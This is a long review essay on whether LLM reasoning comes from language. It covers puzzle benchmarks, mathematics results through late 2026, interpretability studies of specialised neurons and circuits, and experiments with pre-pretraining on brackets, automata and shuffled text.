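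Ordinary LLMs matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper drafted with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen later acknowledged that the paper contained errors, but two of its objections hold up. The Apple group required the models to list every move, and the full list for the largest towers exceeded the models' output limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping for this reason, and the automatic scoring counted this as failure. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves,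 the models could write one for 15 disks.

The other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without anyone being left unprotected with somebody else's partner. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, so the Apple group had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible cases.

Neither objection explains all the results. At about ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes some 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limit of 64,000, yet the models failed at ten disks too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves, although it could solve the five-disk tower, which takes 31. The Apple group suggested that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

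Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they could give their moves a few at a time. They succeeded on River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, even with more than 100 pairs, but these puzzles are easier than they sound. With so many pairs, the boat must hold at least four people, and the puzzle can then be solved by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back.

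Even a low error rate makes a long solution likely to fail. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 1,023 moves without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) reduced such errors by having a small OpenAI model choose one move at a time and settling each move by a vote among several attempts. The system solved a 20-disk tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The prompt gave the model the rule for choosing each move, so the result is evidence of accurate execution but little evidence of an ability to find a plan. Still, it shows that systems built from LLMs can solve such puzzles. The Apple results established that the models of early 2025 could not reliably keep up a long sequence of moves in a single answer.

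### The record in late 2026

Mathematics has changed most. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

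Benchmarks show the same change. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fluency cannot explain results like these, and neither can memory, since nobody had written the new proofs before. All of these systems have had extensive post-training, so their success doesn't show what text prediction alone can do.

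The older examples of uneven ability come from models that are now well behind the best. Tenenbaum notes that in December 2024 o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME but could not play tic-tac-toe. GPT-5.2, which got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders, dates from December 2025.

More recently, OpenAI (2026) estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

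Models are also weak at judging research, and one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may still be a poor judge of which experiment is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test that November with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

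Models also interpret ordinary remarks differently from people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," but the lawn has not been mowed. Most people conclude that Paul did not get the money. In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, but John is not hungry. Many people conclude that the pizza is there anyway.

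People drew the expected conclusion from promises like Mary's more than 88% of the time, and from remarks like the one about pizza 57% of the time. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed strict logic, under which neither conclusion is valid. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza. Reasoning-oriented models did no better than the rest.

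Morosi and colleagues treat this as a failure to reason as people do. But the strict answer is defensible, because the question was what is true "based on what Mary says", and people were divided about the pizza. The result is better evidence that models miss what speakers imply than that they reason badly. The tests date from October and November 2025, so they don't cover the latest models.

### Why ability is uneven

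Training data explains some of the pattern. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure is the same. Disguised Blocksworld and three-pair River Crossing fit this explanation too, since both require a procedure in a form that people have seldom written down. The explanation works less well for recent mathematics, where models have solved problems whose solutions were not in any model's training data.

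Reinforcement learning helps to fill that gap. It works best where a program can check the answer, as with proofs, and there is no comparable check on which research proposal was better or what Mary meant about the pizza. We would therefore expect models to be strong at proofs and weak at research judgement, and they are. This also fits the finding that reasoning-oriented models were no better with implied meaning. But it cannot be the full explanation, because developers can run and time code that serves models, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most of those tasks.

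Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures of perception. Mathematics contests for young children often rely on pictures, such as counting the cubes in a drawing or finding the piece that completes a pattern. If the contest Tenenbaum mentions did, GPT-5.2 may have misread drawings that an eight-year-old understands easily, and its score would be poor evidence about its arithmetic. Researchers can check this by describing the pictures in words and asking the model again. This explanation would not apply to Blocksworld or Mary's remarks, which are already in words.

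Tenenbaum thinks that intelligence begins with a capacity to model the world, whereas LLMs begin with patterns in data and must derive any model of the world from them. He therefore expects them to generalise weakly outside their training and to need carefully chosen data. The o1 model looks like a good example, since it excelled at the AIME but could not play tic-tac-toe, which requires little more than keeping track of a small board and thinking a move or two ahead.

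This explanation does not predict where a model will fail. Blocksworld, a planning task that depends on tracking a changing state, would have been a natural example in 2024, but a year later GPT-5 was solving planning problems about as well as a dedicated program. It also does not follow that predicting text cannot produce a model of the world. BabyLM models score at chance on world knowledge, but the base models in the larger studies improved steadily as they were trained on more text. The explanation would be better supported if models kept failing at simple tasks that require keeping track of a changing situation, even after developers had given them relevant data and rewards. For now, differences in data and rewards explain more of the models' successes and failures.

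### What post-training gains say about language alone

The largest gains in planning came with reasoning models. In 2024, the best ordinary LLM solved fewer than one in twenty disguised Blocksworld problems, while o1 solved more than half. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's data or base model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Still, o1 learned partly from whether its answers were right, a signal that ordinary text does not provide, so its success shows what language and reward can do together.

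Reinforcement learning still depends on the language training that comes before it. A reward for a correct answer contains no instructions for finding one, so it can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes. A base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it. A BabyLM model that guesses at random would sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but it would almost never write a correct 20-step plan. In the systems built so far, training on a great deal of text seems to be what makes correct attempts at such tasks likely enough to reinforce.

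Later training can also bring out an ability that was already there. *Large language models have learned to use language* gives an example. A base model assigns higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, yet it appears unable to say, when asked, whether a sentence is grammatical. It seems to gain that ability after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions and answers, none of which is about grammar. A base model may therefore score poorly on a question only because it has not learned to answer questions.

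The same could be partly true of reasoning. OLMo 2 became better at school mathematics during pretraining, before anyone had rewarded it for a correct answer, so text prediction does produce some reasoning. But its training text included worked mathematics, and improving on school problems is far from producing a new proof. The models trained on plain prose alone are still the BabyLM models, which are so small that a poor score is little evidence of what a larger network could learn from language.

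## Do language and reasoning use the same parts of a model?

In the large language models researchers have examined, the neurons that matter most for grammar are mostly different from those that matter most for arithmetic or predicting how objects behave. The separation is far from complete, and it is weak evidence about where either ability came from.

### Finding the neurons behind a task

An LLM has dozens of layers, each with thousands of neurons. A neuron here is a number that the network recalculates for every token, and its current value is called its activation. Researchers can read and change the activations of an openly released model one by one, which nobody can do with a living human brain.

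To find the neurons a task depends on, researchers use minimal pairs, which are pairs of almost identical prompts with different right answers.

| | First prompt | Second prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The keys on the table … | The key on the table … | are / is |
| Arithmetic | 86 + 15 = | 86 + 16 = | 101 / 102 |

In activation patching, researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activations. They then run the first prompt again, but give one neuron the activation it had on the second. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" weakens, that neuron helps convey that the subject is plural. The method excludes neurons that respond only to the table, because the table is the same in both prompts. In the arithmetic pair, the same procedure identifies neurons that help the model choose 101 over 102.

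Each neuron needs its own run, and a large model has more than a million of them. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron from three passes through the network. Each neuron gets the score

(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient,

where the gradient is how fast the model's preference for the right answer rises as the neuron's activation rises. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and a gradient of 0.2. Its score is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so giving it the singular activation should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.3. A neuron that reacts just as strongly to the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

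This estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only roughly true. Researchers check the estimate by ablation, which means disabling or replacing part of a model to see which abilities get worse. If the neurons behind "are" also matter for addition, ablating them should make the model worse at 86 + 15.

### A language network inside the model?

The simplest kind of ablation sets activations to zero. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, combined it with the method neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences. Setting these units to zero severely impaired the models' language. One Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "fool" repeated without spaces.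 When the same number of randomly chosen units were set to zero instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

The same approach worked less well for other abilities. Of the ten models tested, only three had units that were especially important for hard math problems, and only four had such units for questions about false beliefs.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the zeroed units are a language network. A few neurons in an LLM have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for big differences in activation tends to find them. Merely storing these neurons' values imprecisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero would probably produce gibberish whatever they were for. The comparison with random units does not rule this out, because a random sample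 would contain few such neurons. The objection has less force against AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that the units they identified also responded more to sentences than to equations or C++ code, because that finding does not depend on ablation.

A safer method is to replace a neuron's activation with its activation on a similar prompt, such as the other half of a minimal pair. The network then receives only the kinds of values it normally handles.

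### Do grammar tasks share a circuit?

Ablation can show that a model needs certain neurons, but the model might need many others too. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, they left its connections alone and replaced all other activations with those from the other half of the minimal pair. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

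They did this in five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks tested formal competence:

- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing "he" or "she"
- using words such as "ever" that need a negative
- naming the category that roses belong to
- forming the plural of an invented word

The five functional tasks included naming a country's capital, remembering what was in a box, and choosing a plausible final year for a war that began in 1842.

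| Pair of tasks | Connections in common (median) | Performance that one task's circuit recovers on the other (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 15% | 11% |
| Both functional | 11% | 14% |
| One of each | 11% | 1% or 5%, depending on the direction |

The middle column shows the number of connections that appear in both circuits divided by the number that appear in either. By this measure, the formal tasks do not overlap with each other much more than with the functional tasks, so there is no sign of a single region for grammar. The wording of the functional tasks does not explain the overlap between the two groups, because bare sums such as 25 + 3 and a task that required only copying a random token overlapped with the formal tasks about as much as the worded tasks did.

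For the last column, Hanna and colleagues tried each circuit on the other tasks and calculated

(score using only the circuit − score with everything replaced) ÷ (score of the whole model − score with everything replaced).

A result of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means it contributes nothing. A circuit for one formal task usually did poorly on other formal tasks and even worse on functional tasks. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits did them best, the five formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis with neurons instead of connections.

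The two columns can differ because overlap counts every shared connection equally, though some connections matter far more than others. Two circuits with little overlap may still share a few of the connections that matter most. The last column is therefore the better guide to whether two tasks use the same parts of the model, though its numbers are small.

### Four kinds of task in larger models

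In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper division. They tested six instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks. The tasks fell into four groups, each corresponding to a network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For example, a model might have to say whether a rubber duck floats (physical) or how Ali feels after winning a competition (social).

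The researchers used attribution patching to list the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. For each pair of tasks, they then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same group and 3.0% for tasks in different groups, which means that two tasks from the same group shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two from different groups roughly 6%. Random lists of this length would share about 0.1%, so even tasks from different groups overlap far more than chance would produce.

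Ablation gave a larger contrast. For example, the researchers could take the top neurons for subject–verb agreement and, while the model computed 86 + 15, give them the activations they would have for 86 + 16. If addition depended on those neurons, the model's answer should shift towards 102. The researchers did this for every pair of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the neurons came from another task in the same group, and by 2.5 points when they came from a different group.

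| Group | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the group | Loss on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The language neurons were the most specialised, since losing them barely affected reasoning. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant. In one model, the researchers tried replacing activations with zeros or averages, which produced smaller losses but the same pattern.

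In one demonstration, researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its main language neurons, the model made mistakes in grammar and word formation but got the physics right. Without its main physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The first result resembles the case of S.A., who could calculate but had lost his grammar. The demonstration is only an illustration, because it rests on a single answer from one model.

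These groups of neurons partly overlap. When Han and colleagues counted the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within groups and 10.2% between them. In the one model where they ablated that many neurons, scores on tasks in other groups fell by about 17 points. A small number of neurons are highly specialised, and many others contribute a little to several kinds of task.

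Tasks in the same group also tend to use similar words, such as words for objects and materials in physical problems and for people and feelings in social ones. Shared neurons might therefore reflect vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues tried to recover the four groups from the similarity of the prompts alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, their best attempt scored 0.39, while grouping tasks by their shared neurons scored 0.78.

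They also ran the 46 tasks on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got both halves of a minimal pair right in 77% of the language items but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning items, where guessing would give 25%. It did worse than guessing because it tended to give the same answer to both halves. Its neurons showed a weak division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 received the same prompts as the larger models, so the wording cannot explain the separation between groups in those models. The comparison is less informative about how the separation develops, because GPT-2 is also 200 to 1,000 times smaller than those models and has had no instruction tuning. Following one large model through its training would be a better test.

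Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, controlled for vocabulary more directly by using nearly the same words with two kinds of rule. Some rules, such as the passive, came from real languages. Others depended only on word position, such as putting "doesn't" in fifth place ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"). The real rules shared many more neurons with each other than with the positional ones, and ablating those neurons did more harm to judgements about real grammar. So a model's neurons for grammar do more than detect familiar words.

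None of these models was designed with separate parts for language and reasoning. One theory is that specialisation in the brain saves energy, because fewer neurons have to be active at once. LLMs learn without any pressure to save energy, so something else must be able to produce specialisation. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. If the same neurons handled both verbs and sums, every adjustment that improved one could damage the other. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

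### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that the parts of a model needed for grammar contribute little to reasoning. They disagree about whether different grammar tasks rely on many of the same parts, partly because they chose different tasks. Five of Han's eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those are versions of one task, matching "this" or "these" to a noun. Only two of Hanna and colleagues' five tasks test agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that agreement tasks use the same neurons. Many of Han's physical tasks also share a template, which could raise the overlap within that group.

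The studies also differed in how much of the model they counted. Han and colleagues listed only the neurons with the strongest effects, while Hanna and colleagues had to include enough of the model to do the task. Longer lists include more general-purpose parts. In Han's data, the overlap within groups was 4.3 times the overlap between groups for the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%, which is about the same as Hanna's ratio of 15% to 11%.

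Model size may matter too. Han's smallest model was three times as large as Hanna's largest, and specialisation might increase as models become more capable. Running both methods on the same models and tasks would show how much each of these differences matters. For now, the safest reading is that large models have specialised neurons for grammar and for several kinds of reasoning, but that these abilities also share many components.

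### Understanding what a speaker implies

Some of what we ordinarily call language falls outside the grammar side of this division. One example is pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. When Mary mentions that there is pizza in the oven, for instance, she may be offering some. In people, pragmatics draws partly on the same brain areas as reasoning about other minds.

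In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the same connection in LLMs. Across 48 models, those better at reasoning about other people's thoughts tended to be better at pragmatics (correlation 0.68). Models' scores on this kind of reasoning predicted their pragmatics scores better than general language tests did.

The researchers then searched 20 of these models, both base and fine-tuned, for the units involved in social reasoning. For example, they compared a story in which Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out with one about an out-of-date bus timetable. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a person's belief. Setting the selected units to zero lowered scores on both social reasoning and pragmatics more than zeroing the least responsive units did. Scores on general language tests did not clearly fall.

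Tsvilodub and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. One of their six predictions about the ablations failed, because the loss in pragmatics was not clearly greater than the loss in general language. The ablation also made models worse at keeping track of objects in boxes, so the shared units may partly serve to track any changing situation. Hanna's criticism applies here too, because the researchers set activations to zero. Still, the result fits the scheme of Mahowald and colleagues, who count understanding what people imply as functional competence.

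### Does separation count against language models?

In November 2025, Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, cited evidence from brains in The Verge to argue that human thinking is largely independent of language, so we have little reason to expect better models of language to become intelligent. He described LLMs as tools that "emulate the communicative function of language" (quoted in Landymore, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*).

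This argument also depends on the premise that a network trained on language can learn to do only what the brain's language network does. The brain evidence doesn't support that premise. The language network is one part of a brain, whereas training can adjust an entire LLM in any way that improves its predictions. If a page contains "86 + 15 =", knowing how to add helps predict what comes next. If LLMs had only the equivalent of a language network, ablating their grammar neurons should also have ruined their arithmetic. But in Han's models, ablating those neurons lowered scores on other kinds of task by half a point on average.

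Text prediction seems to be enough to produce some separate machinery for reasoning. Hanna's base models had learned only to predict text, and their circuits for formal tasks were already nearly useless for functional ones. Han's models had also received instruction tuning, which could explain their reasoning machinery, but Han and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's circuits in place. The split in Hanna's base models was modest, however, and their training text included more than ordinary prose.

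Riley could accept this and still hold that such machinery will never achieve much. Most of the tasks in these studies are easy, and having separate neurons for addition is far from general intelligence. But Riley also predicted that AI would only ever remix what people already know. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against that prediction, though the systems that found them had learned from much more than text prediction.

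Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten warn that reasoning can depend on language even when it has its own neurons. For example, they note that sight is not a linguistic process, but hearing a word can help people see an object that would otherwise be invisible to them. This dependence is easier to establish for a base model than for a person. If a base model learns only from text, its neurons for addition developed through training on that text, even if they contribute nothing to its grammar.

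Separate parts can also develop without language. Han and colleagues mention an artificial network that learned to recognise both faces and objects in pictures, and developed a separate part for each. If networks tend to specialise whenever they have to learn several different tasks, specialised parts in an LLM are weak evidence about whether it needed language to acquire them. To find out, researchers have to change what a model learns from and see how this affects its reasoning.

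## Does the ability come from language or from what people have written in it?

Most of an LLM's general ability seems to come from the content of its training text. Training a network on structured but meaningless symbols can help it learn English faster, but no experiment has produced broad reasoning that way. The effects of language and content are hard to separate, though, because word order and vocabulary convey much of a text's meaning.

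### Form and content

Linguistic form is a language's symbols and the ways they combine. Content is what people have recorded in the language, such as facts, methods, arguments and worked solutions. "Divide both sides by three" and "Paint both doors by Friday" have much the same form, but only the first describes a step in algebra.

The ideal experiment would keep or remove each of these independently, and train an identical network on each of the four results.

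| | Content kept | Content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Form kept | Ordinary text | Artificial languages with rules but no subject matter |
| Form damaged | Real sentences with their words shuffled | Random symbols, or real words drawn at random |

If form alone were enough, the network trained on an artificial language would reason about as well as the one trained on ordinary text, and if content alone were enough, the network trained on shuffled sentences would do so. If a model needs both together, ordinary text should improve reasoning by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

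No study has trained networks for all four cells and given them the same tests, partly because a network trained only on brackets cannot answer a question in English, whatever else it has learned. Researchers therefore usually train it on ordinary text afterwards and measure how much the earlier training on the artificial language helped. These experiments use fairly small base models, sometimes with fine-tuning for a particular test, and no reinforcement learning.

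### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained their networks on brackets first. In the artificial language that worked best, every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type later, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. Such a language contains no facts, but predicting the next bracket requires keeping track of which ones are open, much as predicting "are" after "the keys on the table" requires remembering "keys".

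Researchers call this first stage pre-pretraining. Hu and colleagues gave a network with a billion weights about 30 million tokens of brackets, followed by web text. After 1.10 billion tokens in all, it predicted web text as well as an identical network without the brackets did after 1.63 billion. The saving was

1 − 1.10 ÷ 1.63 = 33%.

In smaller networks, early training on brackets helped more than the same number of extra training steps on web text. Early training on random strings made the networks worse, so the kind of early training mattered. Imitation brackets, in which short sequences occurred as often as in the real ones but which did not follow the rule, helped less than the real ones.

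To see what the network had carried over, Hu and colleagues also identified which half of its attention heads (the parts that fetch information from earlier in a text) mattered most for brackets. After the network had learned English, those heads remained more useful than a randomly chosen half.

Other artificial data works too. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used simple programs to generate sequences, for example by sorting a list or removing repeated items. With a few million tokens of this data, a network could match the usual result using only 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual program code, or 86% of the usual informal mathematics. In a tiny network, training on brackets raised accuracy at looking up one of 30 stored values from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the brackets removed the benefit.

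Lee, Han and colleagues suggest in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) that text is useful for pretraining because of its structure rather than its meaning. They trained networks on grids of cells, where each cell's state at the next step depends on its neighbours. Every sequence followed a new, randomly generated rule, so the network had to work out the rule from earlier steps, which resembles in-context learning.

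Lee and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction penalty. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Training first on the grids lowered perplexity on later text by about 4% to 6%, and it helped more than training first on ten times as many tokens of English.

The gains in reasoning were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. In both cases the networks also went through ordinary pretraining and then fine-tuning on practice questions, so the grids may have helped them learn but did not replace what people have written.

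In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) used no English pretraining. They trained copies of GPT-2 on simpler automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and responds only to itself and its two neighbours. They trained each copy on one of the 256 possible rules for how cells respond. They then froze everything except the input and output layers, and trained those layers to continue patterns of coloured shapes and to predict chess moves.

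Networks trained on complex rules generally learned the patterns faster and predicted chess moves better than networks trained on simple rules. Some of the most chaotic rules were less useful, presumably because they contained too little that a network could predict. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", but their results fall far short of showing this, because each network needed further training for every task and continuing a pattern of shapes is a narrow skill.

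### How much of the head start lasts?

Some of these gains may reflect a poor starting point. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee's experiments and again found that the grids lowered perplexity, by 5.4%. They then changed only the size of the random numbers that represent each token when training begins, which lowered perplexity by 9.0% without any grids. Adding the grids after this change made no difference.

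Stern and colleagues also tested whether training on English would have been a better use of the computing. They compared networks trained with equal amounts of computing, and none of the artificial data improved predictions of English more than ordinary text did. Even when a network had only 100 million tokens of English, repeating them worked better than switching to brackets or grids.

Artificial data did better when it was added to the English than when it replaced it. Adding brackets and grids helped networks trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of English, comparable to what a child might hear, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens. Prior practice with structure may therefore help a learner that has little text, but one with plenty seems to learn the same thing from the text.

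*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting benefit in larger networks. In a network with 3 billion weights, training first on brackets raised the average score on ten tests, including reading comprehension and science questions, by 1.3 points. The same number of extra steps on ordinary training text raised it by only 0.2. With 7 billion weights, the gain from brackets was smaller but still present.

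Grammar does not explain this. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared networks of three sizes on four mixtures of text. The brackets steadily improved the average test score in ten of the twelve cases, but steadily improved grammar in only one. The networks also became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. The researchers conclude that brackets teach a network to find things it has already read.

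The other artificial tasks support this explanation. Training on grids, which requires looking back at a particular cell, helped about as much as training on brackets. Removing repeated items from a list requires only a record of what has appeared, and training on that task lowered the average score by 7.2 points. But Jiang and colleagues had found the same task helpful in smaller networks, so a task's effect may depend on how researchers train the network.

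Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi's group did not vary the starting weights, so a better starting point might still remove some of the gain. Other results are also mixed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested training on brackets before several languages, including Czech, Finnish and Albanian, and found that it does not always help. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found that training first on music, artificial grammars or automata made later predictions of text more accurate. But extra text improved accuracy more efficiently, and the improvement from the other material did not reliably carry over to tests of language.

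It is also unclear what the networks retain. In Stern's experiments, they became worse at predicting brackets, grids and even program code as soon as training on English began. But *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that starting with formal logical derivations caused differences between a network's layers that persisted through 100 billion tokens of English. A network could lose the ability to continue a derivation but keep some of the mechanisms it had used to do so, as Hu's findings on attention heads suggest.

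People still design the brackets and the logic exercises, so even this data contains a little human knowledge. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) removes most of that knowledge by having one randomly initialised network generate sequences for another to learn from. Some of what the second network learned carried over to natural data. The paper presents this as a way to study structure that many kinds of data share, not as a replacement for natural data.

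### Sentences in the wrong order

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained a RoBERTa model on books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within each sentence so that no word stayed in its original place. They trained another model on words drawn at random according to how common they are, which removes information about which words occur together as well as their order.

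All the models were then fine-tuned on ordinary sentences for each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last row, which gives 100 times the correlation with human judgements.

| Task | Ordinary text | Shuffled sentences | Random words | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? | 92 | 89 | 67 | 62 |
| Does one sentence follow from or contradict another? | 86 | 83 | 72 | 66 |
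| Do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | 94 | 90 | 59 | 57 |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 52 | 31 | 1 | 8 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on shuffled sentences was on average 3.3 points below the ordinary one, while the model trained on random words was 18 points below. So a model can learn a lot from which words people use together, even if it never sees a grammatical sentence during pretraining. The grammar scores in the last row varied widely between runs, so they are less reliable.

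However, fine-tuning gave the models a chance to learn word order, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may not require much of it. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), showing that models trained on shuffled text retain some information about the original order. They also found that various other tasks require word order, often to a degree that models cannot learn through fine-tuning.

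The shuffled model learned very little grammar in pretraining. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) tried to recover the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject, from models' activations. It recovered about 9% of them from the shuffled model and 82% from BERT, a similar model trained on ordinary text.

Shuffling also damages the content. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), which examines how well models learn distorted languages, gives the example of turning "The earth revolves around the sun" into "The sun revolves around the earth", which uses the same words but is false. A shuffled sentence keeps its topic but loses much of the information about that topic. Arguments and methods lose the most, and they are the content most likely to teach reasoning. Sinha's result therefore shows that associations between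 words are enough for many short classification tasks, but not that a model could learn to reason from shuffled proofs.

Models that have already learned from ordinary text handle scrambled word order much better. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), researchers took written-out reasoning about problems from the AIME mathematics contest, shuffled its words into random order, and gave it to models. The models gave the right answer 62% to 90% of the time. When random words replaced the originals, they were right less than 3% of the time. But the original reasoning may have contained the answer, in which case the models only had to find it.

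### Which documents teach a model to reason?

Researchers can also leave the training text intact and estimate which documents a model's answers depend on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

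The answer to a factual question often appeared in the most influential documents, and different factual questions depended on different documents. The answers to simple mathematical questions usually did not appear in the influential documents, and a document that helped with one question tended to help with others of the same type. Many of these documents showed how to do that kind of calculation, using a formula or a program.

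The evidence from influence functions suggests that the models had learned methods they could apply to new numbers, rather than recalling answers. This supports the idea that their ability came from what people have written, since people wrote down the worked methods. The evidence covers only simple mathematics and a small part of the training data. Influence functions can only estimate each document's effect, because retraining a large model without each document in turn is impractical.

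Program code appears especially useful. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that adding code to pretraining improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% compared with text alone. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty et al., 2024) found that a larger share of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, but could harm performance on grammar and knowledge of the world.

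These gains could come from the strict structure of programming languages or from what people have written in them. Programs contain methods that people have worked out, comments that explain those methods, and variable names that show what the numbers stand for. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare models trained on real programs with models trained on random programs that follow the same rules but do nothing useful.

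The timing of the code may also matter. In one of Stern's comparisons, using the first 1% of the computing for code raised a combined score on 22 tests from 0.088 to 0.104, while using it for a different collection of web text raised the score to 0.106. So code had no advantage over ordinary writing when it came first.

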